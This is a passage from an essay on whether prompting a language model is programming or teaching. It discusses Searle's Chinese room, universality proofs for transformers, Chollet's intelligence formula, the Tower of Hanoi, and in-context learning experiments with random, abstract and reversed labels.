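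William Rapaport's definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also quotes, requires a step to be unambiguous *for the executor*, who must know how to do it, be able to do it, and know what to do next. "Check that there is a receipt" meets this condition for a clerk who has handled hundreds of receipts, but not for a laptop that has only a form to go on. The same sentence can therefore be part of an algorithm for one reader and not for another. For a language model, it depends on the model and on how odd the receipt is. On this view, the objection from ambiguity is largely about background knowledge. To carry out the four lines of code, a machine needs only the rules of the programming language, which fix what each construct does. To carry out the English rule, it also needs some knowledge of offices, so in this respect the prompt resembles the clerk's instructions rather than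 the code.

Unpredictable execution looks like a stronger reason to say that a prompt is not a program. Reynolds and McDonell call natural language "indeterministic" and point out that a model may continue an ambiguous prompt in any of the ways that different people might. For example, a user who asks GPT-3 to be thorough, explain things simply and tell him when he is wrong may get a comic dialogue in which he is always wrong.

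Part of the unpredictability comes from a setting called the temperature, τ. A model gives each possible next token a score *z*, and the software turns the scores into probabilities proportional to e^(*z*/τ). If "approve" scores 2 and "Maria" scores 0, and these are the only options, the probability of approval at τ = 1 is e²/(e² + 1), or about 88%, so roughly 12 of every 100 identical claims go to Maria. At τ = 0.5, the probability of approval rises to 98%. If the software always takes the highest-scoring token, all the claims are approved. Programmers also often write code that draws random numbers, so randomness alone doesn't rule out a prompt being a program.

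A harder problem remains even without the randomness, because nobody can tell from reading a prompt what it will make a model do. Dingler (2026), in *From Prompt Engineering to Programmatic Prompting*, cites a study in which the March 2023 version of GPT-4 got 84% right on a task and the June version got 51% on the same task. New versions of ordinary software can also change what old code does. But Duncan treats a program as a specification of correct behaviour for the machine that runs it, so a machine that departs from it is malfunctioning. A laptop that approved a 60-euro claim while running the four lines would be broken. If one version of a model accepts the photographed till slip and the next rejects it, the English rule doesn't determine which version is wrong.

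### The man with the English rule book

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, shut in a room with Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man follows the rules to choose which characters to pass back, going only by their shapes, and the rules are so good that the people outside mistake his answers for a native speaker's. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

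In Searle's story the English rule book is the program, so writing instructions in English for a reader who understands English doesn't make them a lesson. The man understands every rule he follows but has no idea what task the rules serve. If the slips were Chinese expense claims, he could approve a taxi fare correctly without knowing that money was involved, and he would notice the two halves of a headset only if the book told him to compare certain shapes across slips. The clerk who hears the 50-euro rule, by contrast, knows what it is about before she applies it.

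The best-known reply to Searle is that the man is only one component, and the whole system of man, book and paper might understand Chinese, just as a person understands English although none of her neurons does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and work outside the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not know what any of the characters meant.

That dispute is unresolved, but we can judge generality without settling it, because generality concerns the range of tasks a system can do or learn. The reply is useful for that judgement because it draws attention to the book. If the room handles an odd question well, whoever wrote the book prepared it to do so. A language model is a less clear case. Nobody wrote its weights with split headset claims in mind, although many people whose writing it was trained on had surely met something like them.

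### The same words in two practices

Dingler distinguishes two ways of working with prompts, though the wording may be identical in both. He reserves "prompt engineering" for an interaction technique in which a person types an instruction, reads the output and tries again. He uses "programmatic prompting" for an engineering discipline that treats prompts as parts of a software system. His example of the first is a message asking for a short summary, without apologies, of a customer's support ticket. In the second, the same request is stored in a file with a version number, an owner and a stated requirement, for instance that the severity rating must agree with a written standard on at least 97% of 114 reference tickets.

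He insists that this is a difference in kind. He says five reference tickets let you measure the same thing as five thousand, only less well, but without a recorded standard there is nothing to measure, so it makes no sense to ask whether a new version is worse. This seems too strong, because Maria would notice if the expenses desk began sending her every taxi fare, even though she has never written down what she wants from it. Without a record she can't measure the decline well or prove it to others, which is a good reason to keep one.

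Dingler distinguishes careful management of instructions from improvisation. A firm can do either with software or with staff, so the distinction doesn't separate programs from lessons. A ten-line script that a programmer writes, runs once and deletes has no owner or tests, but it is still a program. A bank may give its tellers numbered procedures, test them on reference cases and retest after each revision, but the tellers are still people learning a job.

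### Five dividing lines and some hard cases

The arguments so far and the criteria of Turing and McCarthy suggest five places to draw a line between programming and teaching. The table applies all five to the four systems at the expenses desk.

| Proposed line | Code | Classifier | Language model with the rule in its prompt | Clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the instruction in everyday language? | No | No, it gets numbers | Yes | Yes |
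| Is it a command or a description? | Command | Neither, it gets past decisions | Command | Command |
| Must the instructor know the insides? | No, only the programming language | Partly, to choose inputs and a training method | No | No |
| Who works out the method? | The programmer | The training software, from the desk's decisions | Maria, with gaps for the model to fill | Maria, with gaps for the clerk to fill |
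| Can the system query, repair or extend the rule? | No | No, beyond scoring new amounts | Sometimes, if the harness lets it | Yes, unless she has orders not to |

Language alone can't separate prompts from programs, because some programs are written in English sentences. In Inform 7, a programming language for interactive fiction, a program can begin "The Office is a room. The box is a container in the Office." Anyone can read this, but it is code, and the compiler accepts only sentences that follow patterns its designers provided. An author who writes that there's a box in the office, somewhere near the door, gets an error message.

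McCarthy's contrast between commands and descriptions does no better. In the programming language Prolog, the first half of the expenses rule looks like this:

```
approve(Claim) :- amount(Claim, A), A < 50, receipt(Claim).
```

A reader can take the line either as a statement that a claim deserves approval if its amount is under 50 and it has a receipt, or as a procedure that looks up the amount, compares it with 50 and then checks for the receipt. As Rapaport observed, Prolog supports both readings.

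Turing's schoolmaster was not allowed to know how his pupil worked, but programmers usually don't know how their machines work inside either. A programmer using a modern language needn't know where in memory the machine keeps a variable, partly because the language is designed to handle that for her. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues similarly designed LMQL so that users could write programs for a language model without knowing how it splits text into tokens. A programmer does know what each line of her program is supposed to do, whereas even developers who have written dozens of prompts are bad at predicting a model's behaviour, according to research that Dingler cites. But this is a difference in how well the instructor can foresee the result, and a new manager may foresee her clerk's behaviour no better.

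Asking who worked out the method gets closer to the sceptic's concern, but we can't tell that from the wording of an instruction. In a small trial that Dingler ran, a model with 120 billion parameters rated the severity of eight support tickets. The first prompt specified only the form of the output, and the model rated six tickets correctly. The same model was then shown its failures and the correct answers, which people had supplied. It inferred criteria for the three severity levels, wrote them into the prompt, and got seven right. One extra ticket out of eight is no evidence of a better method, but the new prompt did contain a method, as a manager's instructions might, and the model had written it. So the distinction holds only if it depends on who worked out the steps for the task, and the enormous amount of text used to train the model may have contributed to those steps.

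The last distinction concerns what a system does when its instructions don't cover a case. When a compiler reports a missing bracket or a search box suggests another spelling, it is because a programmer foresaw that type of mistake and chose the response. A clerk, however, can ask about a receipt in a currency nobody has mentioned. A language model can too, provided that its harness gives it somewhere to put the question. An LMQL mask that permits only "approve" and "Maria" removes this ability without changing the model's weights. Strict orders would do much the same to the clerk, who would become Turing's paper machine until somebody lifted them.

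Models may also fail to use the freedom they have. In Dingler's trial, the winning prompt contained some of the model's own deliberation and a guideline that broke off in the middle, and the model still worked from it. A clerk who got a memo like that would probably ask for the rest, though the comparison is a little unfair because the model in Dingler's trial had nobody to ask.

Two of the five distinctions therefore hold: who worked out the method for the task, and what the system can do where the instruction leaves something open. Both are matters of degree. The sceptic's argument needs a sharper distinction, and it gets one by using "program" in two senses. A prompt is a program in Moor's broad sense, but that sense doesn't require anyone to have worked out the task beforehand. A laptop's breadth is unimpressive because somebody has settled every step of its programs in advance, and in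 that narrower sense most prompts are at best partly programs.

The same prompt can be more of a program for one expense claim than for another. A rough way to estimate how much is to give the prompt to several competent readers, human or machine, and see how far their decisions agree for reasons that are in the text. They should all approve the 45-euro taxi fare, because the rule settles it, and the language model does little there beyond what the four lines of code do. They might well disagree about the photographed till slip, and each decision would come mainly from what the reader knew before reading the rule.

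## Formal results: universal machines and how much an instruction supplies

A prompt that left the model nothing to decide would be a program even in the narrower sense. Computer scientists have proved that, given such prompts, a single language model could in principle do every task a computer can do. The comparison with a laptop is therefore exact. But this ability doesn't make the model intelligent, because some extremely simple machines have it too. To judge intelligence, we also need to know how much of each task's solution was already in the instructions.

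### One transformer for every computable function

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, studied the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. They proved that one transformer of finite size, with fixed weights, can compute every computable function, meaning every function whose output some step-by-step procedure can work out. For each function φ there is a prompt π such that, for every input *x*,

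readout(generate(π · tokenize(*x*))) = φ(*x*).

Here "tokenize" translates the input into the transformer's symbols, the dot joins it to the prompt, "generate" produces text one token at a time, and "readout" picks the answer out of that text. "Tokenize" and "readout" run too quickly to do the computing themselves. The prompt cannot be a list of answers, because it is finite and there may be infinitely many inputs. Earlier proofs allowed a different transformer for each function, while this one uses a single transformer and changes only the prompt.

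The proof relies on some idealisations. The transformer may write as many intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, as it needs before answering. Its arithmetic is exact, and it always picks the highest-scoring token. Attention sets how much each earlier token contributes. In the proof it goes entirely to the best-matching tokens, whereas a real model spreads it across tokens in varying amounts. Without the intermediate steps, a transformer of this kind can't even determine whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones.

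The construction goes as follows:

1. Qiu and colleagues define a simple machine with two endless tapes, A and B, which hold zeros and ones. A head on each tape points to one cell. The machine can halt, move a head left or right, write 0 or 1, and jump to another instruction if a cell holds 0 or if it holds 1. They prove that such machines can compute everything a Turing machine can, and nearly as fast.
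2. They write the machine's instructions out as a prompt. Most instructions take one token. A jump takes several, with a plus or minus sign for each instruction the machine has to move forward or back. The whole vocabulary has 23 tokens.
3. The transformer records each instruction it carries out in its chain of thought. It has no other memory of the tapes, so it works out where a head is from the recorded moves, and what a cell holds from the recorded writes.
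4. The input enters as if it were part of this record, in the form of steps that write it onto tape A and then return to the first instruction.
5. Qiu and colleagues choose the network's weights by hand so that it does all this. For example, if *u* and *v* are each 0 or 1, the network computes "*u* and *v*" as the larger of *u* + *v* − 1 and 0.

In this notation, apart from the markers at each end, a prompt for flipping one bit on tape A would be:

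```
A? + + + @ A1 # A0 #
```

If the cell holds 1, the machine jumps three instructions forward, writes 0 and halts. Otherwise it goes to the next instruction, writes 1 and halts. The prompt specifies every step, as the four lines of code at the expenses desk did. The theorem shows that a transformer can be a universal machine like a laptop, but the prompts it covers aren't in English and leave nothing to judgement.

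### Hand-built weights and trained weights

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would produce them. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) reports that random training has zero probability of producing such a transformer with a limited chain of thought. Actual training isn't random, so this result doesn't rule out success, but the proof alone doesn't show that a commercial model has suitable weights.

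Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, raise a different objection, that many proofs, including the one by Qiu and colleagues, describe a family of ever larger transformers instead of one machine. These proofs let the context window, the stretch of text a model can process at once, and the precision of the arithmetic grow with the length of the computation, but a real model has a fixed window and fixed precision. One can extend a laptop's finite memory by adding a disk, without touching its processor, whereas a longer window and finer arithmetic change the model itself.

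Cui and colleagues show that what a fixed model can compute depends heavily on its harness. If the harness replaces old text with a summary whenever the window fills up, the system can do no more than a machine with a constant amount of memory, so it can't, for instance, check whether two arbitrarily long strings are identical. If the harness instead adds each new token to the end of a long string and moves the window along, the system can match a machine whose memory grows in proportion to the input. A harness that can run Python programs makes the system universal whatever the model does, because the computer running those programs is already universal.

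Researchers have nevertheless made trained models carry out the core steps of a universal computer. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, used a Lag system, an old model of computation that works on a string of symbols. The system reads the first few symbols, finds the matching rule, adds the symbols it prescribes to the end of the string, and moves along the string. They found one prompt that made Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro apply all 2,027 rules of a universal Lag system correctly.

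In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) did the same with Meta's Llama 4 and a system of 1,857 rules, each of which turns two symbols into one or two others. An automated search found the prompt by trial and error, using the rules the model got wrong as feedback. So trained models can be programmed in the strict sense, at least with the right prompt and software to manage the string. But at each step the model looks up a pair of symbols in a table, and somebody has to write the program for any particular task into the string.

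### Thirty rules are enough

Lewandowski and colleagues built their Lag system to imitate a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. Such a machine needs at most 30 rules, one for each combination of state and symbol, and they would fit on an index card. Given the right tape and enough time, it could run payroll, play chess or carry out every calculation in a language model, but few people would call its rules intelligent.

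They also got untrained networks with random weights to run all 1,857 rules, by training two smaller networks to find an encoding of the symbols that made the random network respond correctly. Much of the fitting therefore went into the encoding, while the random network's own weights stayed fixed. They conclude that training makes a language model easier to program, because people can then use ordinary language, but that it isn't the source of the model's universality.

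Turing pointed out that a clerk with pencil, paper and a strict rule book is universal too. The clerk, the laptop, the random network and the index card all have this property, so universality by itself can't be a sign of general intelligence.

Lewandowski and colleagues draw a bolder conclusion, that one can in principle blame any failure of a language model on its prompt, because some prompt for the right behaviour must exist. In that sense one could also blame any failure of the index card on its tape. But finding the prompt may be most of the task, and whoever finds it has done that part. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also warns that a computation may be possible in theory without being easy or efficient. We want to know how well a machine does when nobody has worked everything out for it beforehand.

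### Chollet's measure of intelligence

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the Google AI researcher François Chollet, proposes a measure meant to capture this. Chollet distinguishes skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. We take a person's skill at chess as a sign of intelligence because people have to learn chess, whereas a chess program may have got its skill from its makers.

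Chollet argues that when an engineer writes a solution into a program, "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's". The program is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof. He thinks training can also produce skill without intelligence. With unlimited examples, a system could store a suitable action for almost every situation in a video game, look up the nearest stored situation each time, and play superbly without being able to do anything else. Developers can thus produce skill with either built-in knowledge or data.

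In slightly simplified notation, his formula for a system's intelligence is

*I* = average over tasks *T* of [ *ω* · *θ* · Σ *p*(*C*) · *GD* / (*P* + *E*) ].

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *I* is the system's intelligence over a chosen range of tasks, which Chollet calls its scope, and *T* is one of those tasks.
- *θ* is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and *ω* is the value the evaluator places on reaching it.
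- *C* is a curriculum, the sequence of situations, responses and feedback in training, and *p*(*C*) is its probability. The sum Σ includes only curricula that bring the system up to *θ*, so a learner that succeeds only sometimes gets a lower score.
- *P* stands for priors, the share of the solution that the system already contains before training.
- *E* stands for experience, the share that training supplies. It counts only information that is relevant to the task and new to the system.
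- *GD* is generalisation difficulty, the share of the solution that the system still lacks if it has only its initial knowledge and the simplest program that fits its training.

Chollet measures these shares with algorithmic complexity. The complexity *H*(*s*) of a string *s* is the length of the shortest program that prints it, and *H*(*s* | *r*) is the length of the shortest program that prints *s* when it can use *r*. Let *S* be the shortest program that solves the task to level *θ*, *F* the shortest program that does perfectly in training, and *M*₀ the system before training. At training step *t*, the system is *M*ₜ and it receives data *d*ₜ. Then

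*P* = [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *M*₀)] / *H*(*S*)

*E* = Σₜ [*H*(*S* | *M*ₜ) − *H*(*S* | *M*ₜ, *d*ₜ)] / *H*(*S*)

*GD* = *H*(*S* | *F*, *M*₀) / *H*(*S*).

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty (*GD*) with a program that has to label numbers true or false. The training examples are −0.75, which is false, and 0.15, which is true. The simplest rule that fits them is "true if positive", but this rule mislabels the next case, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one labels −0.1 correctly. If the simplest rule that fits the training examples also works on every new case, *GD* is zero, and so is the score.

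A system with the complete solution hard-coded has *P* = 1 and *GD* = 0, so it scores zero too. This gives the sceptic a reason, missing from the comparison with the laptop, to discount a laptop's payroll program without equally discounting a trained mathematician.

### Where an instruction belongs in the formula

The formula has no separate term for an instruction in English. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticizes Chollet's definition for not specifying whether doing a task from a prompt is enough to meet it. We can treat the instruction as a prior, as experience, or as neither, and the choice makes a large difference.

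Suppose the shortest solution for the expenses desk is 100 bits long, which is unrealistically small but makes the arithmetic easy. A language model's training has already supplied 60 of those bits, which cover things like what receipts are and how people split claims. Maria's rule supplies the other 40, including the 50-euro limit. The model gets no practice claims and always succeeds, and *ω* and *θ* are both 1.

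If the rule counts as experience, *P* is 0.6 and *E* and *GD* are both 0.4, because the model lacked 40 of the 100 bits before Maria spoke. The score is 0.4/(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.4. If the software company puts the same sentence into the product before selling it, the rule is part of the initial system, so *P* is 1, *GD* is 0 and the score is 0. If the rule merely defines the task, it counts as neither priors nor experience, and the score is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Strictly, *S* would also change in this case, because the skill would then be following whatever rule comes with the claims. The model handles every claim the same way under all three descriptions.

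Chollet's text supports counting the instruction as experience, because he writes that a curriculum can represent teaching. But a new laptop contains nothing about expenses, so *P* is 0 and *GD* is 1. If a programmer loads the complete 100-bit solution and that counts as experience, *E* is 1. The laptop then scores 1/(0 + 1) = 1, more than twice the language model's score, because it started with nothing relevant and the programmer supplied the whole solution.

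Chollet clearly doesn't intend this. He wants to measure how a system copes with situations that neither it nor its developer has met before, and he would treat the loaded program as the developer's work. The laptop then scores zero. But the formula gives this sensible result only after somebody has decided that the programmer is a developer and not a teacher. For Maria and her rule, that decision is what's in dispute, so the formula can't settle it.

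### Ten disks and 1,023 moves

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle can be used to measure what an instruction supplies. It has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player has to move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, one can move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest to its destination, and then move the *n* − 1 on top of it. This takes *m*(*n*) = 2*m*(*n* − 1) + 1 moves, or 2ⁿ − 1. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, and no method takes fewer.

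At each step there are at most three legal moves. The smallest disk can go to either of the other pegs, and at most one move is possible between those two pegs. Choosing among three options takes log₂3 ≈ 1.585 bits, so the full list of 1,023 moves carries at most about 1,620 bits. Each extra disk roughly doubles the list, which has over a million moves for twenty disks, but the same few lines describe the method for any number of disks.

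| What the instructor supplies | For ten disks | For eleven disks | What is left for the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal and the rules | A few sentences | One number changes | Find a method and carry it out |
| The method | A few lines | One number changes | Turn the method into moves and keep track of them |
| The move list | 1,023 moves, at most about 1,620 bits | 2,047 moves, at most about 3,240 bits | Copy the moves without losing the place |

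Someone who knows only the goal and the rules has to work out how to solve the puzzle. A computer can search all 3¹⁰ = 59,049 legal arrangements of ten disks, but that is far too many for a person, who has to discover that the puzzle for ten disks contains the puzzle for nine.

Being told the method removes that problem, but the system still has to apply the method to nine disks, then to eight, and so on, while remembering which larger jobs it has yet to finish. It must also make no mistakes. If it gets each move right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete all 1,023 moves in only about 36% of attempts. A language model that fails the puzzle in an experiment therefore hasn't necessarily misunderstood the method.

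How much is left also depends on the method the instructor chooses. For ten disks, the player can instead start by moving the smallest disk, then make the only legal move that leaves it where it is, and keep alternating. The smallest disk always moves from the starting peg to the spare, then to the destination, then back to the start. These instructions are about as short as the others, but the player no longer has to remember unfinished jobs.

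With the move list, the system only has to copy the moves to solve the puzzle for ten disks, but the list won't help it with eleven unless it learns something from the pattern. The first 511 moves take nine disks to the spare peg, and the last 511 repeat the same pattern with the pegs in different roles. A good pupil could notice this, treat the list as a worked example, and work out a method that also solves the puzzle for eleven disks.

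The puzzle also reveals a gap in Chollet's formula, which doesn't count the computation needed to work things out. A few lines of code can print the entire list of moves, so the list's algorithmic complexity is tiny, however long it is on paper. Another short program could find the same moves from the goal and the rules alone, by searching all the arrangements. In terms of algorithmic complexity, somebody who knows only the goal already has nearly all the information in the method and the move list. The formula is by design based on the assumption that Turing called a fallacy, that whoever has a fact also has all its consequences.

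Chollet acknowledges that his formula counts only information, and suggests that others could add terms for computation, time, energy or risk. As it stands, the formula barely distinguishes between telling someone the goal of the puzzle and telling them how to solve it. If it included a term for computation, discovering the method would count as an achievement.

### Measuring priors and comparing learners

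Critics have other objections to the measure, and the hardest to answer is that nobody can calculate *P*. No program can find the algorithmic complexity of every string, and even a rough estimate would require finding everything in a system that bears on the task. That is hopeless for a language model trained on a large part of the internet, and the clerk's schooling is no easier to measure.

Chollet concedes that measuring prior knowledge in full would generally be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors and the same range of tasks, by how much experience each needs to reach a fixed level of skill. He also says a test should list the knowledge it assumes, which should be close to what psychologists think people are born with, such as a sense of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. He admits that exactly what knowledge is innate in humans is still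 an open problem. His paper introduces a first benchmark built on this plan, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), and newer versions have followed.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) objects that the definition leaves unclear which kind of learning to test, assumes that learners improve at a constant rate, and ignores that most learning has no definite end. Chollet partly answers the last two points. His formula adds up the experience needed to reach *θ*, whether progress was steady or not, and *θ* provides an end point. But he calls the choice of *θ* subjective, and that choice can decide the result. A clerk who masters the ordinary claims in a morning and then stops improving beats a slower colleague if *θ* is low, but loses if *θ* is high enough to include split receipts.

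*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that everything we mean by intelligence reduces to it. Chollet would probably agree. He writes that many definitions may be valid and offers his as a useful guide for research.

To deal with the problem of priors and keep the comparison fair, he excludes language from the test, along with everything else people have to learn, and advises against using it on systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes. But following the expenses rule takes English and some knowledge of offices. So although the test can compare how people and machines learn from a few examples, it can't show how much credit a language model deserves for doing what Maria told it.

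## Experiments with examples: does the model learn the task or recognise it?

Maria could paste twenty old decisions into the prompt instead of stating the expenses rule, and let the model continue the pattern. If it then handles new claims correctly, it may have learned the 50-euro limit from the decisions, as a new clerk could by reading the files. Or its training text may have included hundreds of expenses policies, so that the decisions only showed it which one to apply. Reynolds and McDonell called this second possibility "task location", because the examples locate an ability the model already has from training.

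If task location explained everything, so that examples only pointed a model to tasks it had learned in training, language models would be much less teachable than they look. Giving a model examples would be like opening the calculator on a laptop, which doesn't teach the laptop to add. Training would have fixed the model's range for good. That range might still be enormous, like that of a very large software library, but a firm couldn't use examples to teach the model a rule unlike anything in its training text.

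### How examples could pick out a task

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, describe an earlier theory that puts task location in mathematical form. It treats each training document as the product of some hidden concept, such as a particular task. The model then uses the examples in a prompt as evidence about which concept it is dealing with, following Bayes' rule:

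p(task | examples) ∝ p(task) · p(examples | task).

Suppose training has taught a model two expenses policies, one with a limit of 50 euros and one with a limit of 100. They are equally common, and clerks apply either one correctly 90% of the time. The prompt shows a 70-euro claim, with a receipt, that went to Maria. This outcome has a probability of 0.9 under the 50-euro policy and 0.1 under the other, so the probability of the 50-euro policy rises from 50% to 90%. A second claim like it raises the figure to 0.9²/(0.9² + 0.1²), or 98.8%, which would explain how a handful of examples can help so much. But if the firm's limit is 63 euros, even a thousand old decisions won't teach the model that limit, because it can only divide the probability between 50 and 100.

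Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved that if the training text is a mixture of hidden tasks, a model with fixed weights can efficiently pick up those tasks from examples. They concluded that in this setting the model is mostly identifying the task rather than learning it. But this conclusion depends on the setting. A model might instead have learned the general form of an expenses policy, with the limit left open, and could then infer the limit of 63 from the old decisions. *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) uses "real learning" for cases like this, where a model infers a function from a continuous or combinatorial range of possibilities rather than just choosing from a fixed set of skills.

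### GPT-3's learning curve

The idea that models learn from prompts became prominent with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave it tasks with no examples, one example or several, without changing its weights. The tasks included translation, unscrambling words, three-digit arithmetic and using a new word in a sentence. With several examples, GPT-3 sometimes came close to systems trained specifically for the task. *When Context Sticks* (2026) credits this work with the picture of learning as two loops. Training adjusts the weights over many tasks in the outer loop, and the trained model then adapts to one task in the inner loop, using the examples in its prompt.

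The scores look like a learning curve. On French-to-English translation, the 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got a BLEU score of 22.4 with no examples, 31.4 with one and 38.3 with 64. Reynolds and McDonell blamed the prompt for the low starting score. Their bare prompt scored 33.3 without examples, and adding ten examples raised that by only 0.1. However, none of their prompts reached 38.3, and limits on OpenAI's service kept them from repeating the test with 64 examples.

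Translation can't settle the matter, since everyone agrees that GPT-3 already knew French. To separate learning from recognition, researchers began altering the labels, the answers attached to the examples. At the expenses desk, the alterations would look like this:

| Labels in the examples | 45-euro fare with receipt | 60-euro headset with receipt | What the examples still convey |
|---|---|---|---|
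| Correct | approve | Maria | The kind of task and the rule |
| Random | approve or Maria, by coin toss | approve or Maria, by coin toss | The kind of task only |
| Abstract | 7 | 3 | The rule, without telling words |
| Reversed | Maria | approve | A rule that conflicts with the usual one |

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that replacing the correct labels in a prompt's examples with random ones lowered scores by only 0 to 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. They tested six models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, using two methods of getting an answer from each. Each prompt normally contained 16 examples. The 26 datasets covered tasks such as detecting hate speech, spotting paraphrases and completing sentences, but they ran GPT-3 on only six of these.

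Other features of the examples mattered more. When Min and colleagues replaced the example texts with unrelated sentences, scores fell by 3 to 16 points in three of the four set-ups they tried. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Examples that left out either the texts or the labels were hardly better than no examples. So the models did use the prompt, mainly to pick up what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and how to set them out.

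Min and colleagues concluded that if learning means picking up the link between inputs and labels, their models did not learn new tasks from the prompt. On a looser definition that includes adapting to the inputs and the format, the models did learn them. The researchers endorsed the idea of task location and suspected that it also applies to instructions.

The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it first seems. Random labels don't contain a rule, and a sensible clerk would also fall back on what she knew about expenses if somebody had scrambled the decisions in the firm's files. The result shows that models can do familiar tasks without informative labels, but not that they ignore such labels when they have them. Some effects were also much larger than the average. On one dataset of financial news, random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, by nearly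 14 points.

### Abstract and reversed labels

Pan and colleagues measured recognition and learning separately, using 16 classification datasets and three families of models, GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. To measure recognition, they gave the models examples with random labels, from which a model could tell what kind of task it was but could not learn the rule. To measure learning, they removed every description of the task and replaced the labels with numbers, letters or symbols, reassigned for each prompt, so that a model could succeed only by using how the inputs were paired with the labels.

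Recognition hardly depended on model size. With eight randomly labelled examples, the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points, and larger models or more examples added little. With abstract labels, more examples steadily improved the performance of large models but barely helped small ones, which did badly throughout. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with the real ones. Min and colleagues had tested mostly smaller models, so they had seen mainly recognition.

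*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) made the test harder by reversing the labels, so that "positive" stood for a negative review. The researchers scored answers against the true labels, so a model following the examples should do worse than guessing. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with reversed ones, averaged over the two-category datasets. If it had reversed every answer, it would have scored 9.7%, so it followed the examples for most of its answers, but not all. The original GPT-3 models never fell clearly below the 50% expected from guessing.

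Training Google's PaLM to follow written instructions apparently strengthened both its ability to learn from examples and its reliance on what words usually mean. It became better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points in the smallest model. With reversed labels, the original PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while the instruction-trained versions did no worse than guessing. But text-davinci-002, which had also been trained on instructions, still reversed most of its answers.

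Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, also found that models could learn truly new tasks from examples but struggled to overcome preferences acquired in training. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked task recognition and task learning through training and found that the two abilities compete. The stronger the competition, the worse the model was at using examples.

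This rules out the strictest version of task location, in which examples only select a task the model already knows. How much the models learned is less clear. If a model can already tell good reviews from bad ones, the labels 7 and 3 can be assigned in only two ways, so the assignment carries one bit of information. With six familiar categories, there are 720 ways, or about 9.5 bits. The model also has to work out which distinction the labels follow, but it may well have learned that distinction in training. Pan and colleagues concede that what they call task learning could be an advanced form of recognition.

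### Nine formal tasks

The meanings of words can help a model less on tasks that contain little natural language. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested four models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Phi-3.5 and Mixtral) on nine such tasks, generating nearly 1.9 million predictions. One task was to decide whether a string such as 10100 contains an even number of zeros. Others involved recognising a pattern, checking whether one half of a string mirrors the other, solving mazes, and adding up figures for a vending machine.

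Software generated the strings at random, following set probabilities. For the tests, de Wynter changed those probabilities by up to 0.85, so that the test strings looked less and less like the examples. De Wynter also deliberately mislabelled 5% of the strings. A model that had learned the rule would therefore score about 95% at most, and a higher score might mean that it had memorised the data.

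More examples helped. In seven of the nine tasks, the best average score came with 50 or 100 examples, whereas most demonstrations of in-context learning use only a handful. On one maze task, the average score for prompts with no task description rose from 9% with two examples to 77% with a hundred. Part of that rise came from learning the answer format, since de Wynter counted wrongly formatted answers as errors and the two-example prompts produced many of them.

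The models' best average scores were 94% on recognising patterns, 80% on counting zeros, 63% on solving mazes and 16% on the vending-machine sums. The scores for pattern recognition and maze solving differed by 31 points, although a finite-state machine, a very simple computer with a fixed amount of memory, can do either task. A small neural network trained to count zeros scored 95% on that task, more than any of the language models, though it had 2,000 examples to learn from.

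Performance also fell when the test strings differed from the examples. The decline was mild for most prompts, with a fitted slope of −0.4 for bare examples, but it averaged −1.4 when the examples included a chain of thought. Much of that steeper decline came from GPT-4o, which had a slope of −2.7. Chain-of-thought prompts had scored best on four of the tasks, but they were also the most sensitive to this difference between examples and test strings. A model whose performance falls in this way may be picking up features that happen to be common in the examples instead of the rule.

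In another test, de Wynter replaced the instructions with nonsense and left the examples unchanged. Dickson (2025), in *LLM in-context learning (ICL) is learning, but not how you think*, quotes one of the replacements, "Every zumpus is a shumpus." With few examples, accuracy sometimes dropped to zero, but with many it came close to the scores for meaningful instructions. The models were evidently getting the task from the examples, and with enough of them the description added little. But GPT-4o did at least as well on average when every example had the same negative label, which is odd if it was learning the boundary between the two labels.

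De Wynter concluded that in-context learning meets a mathematical definition of learning but is a weak form of it. The definition comes from "probably approximately correct" learning, in which a learner has to find, with high probability, a rule that makes few errors on new cases. De Wynter also requires the rule to keep working when the new cases come from a different source, and the models did worst on such cases.

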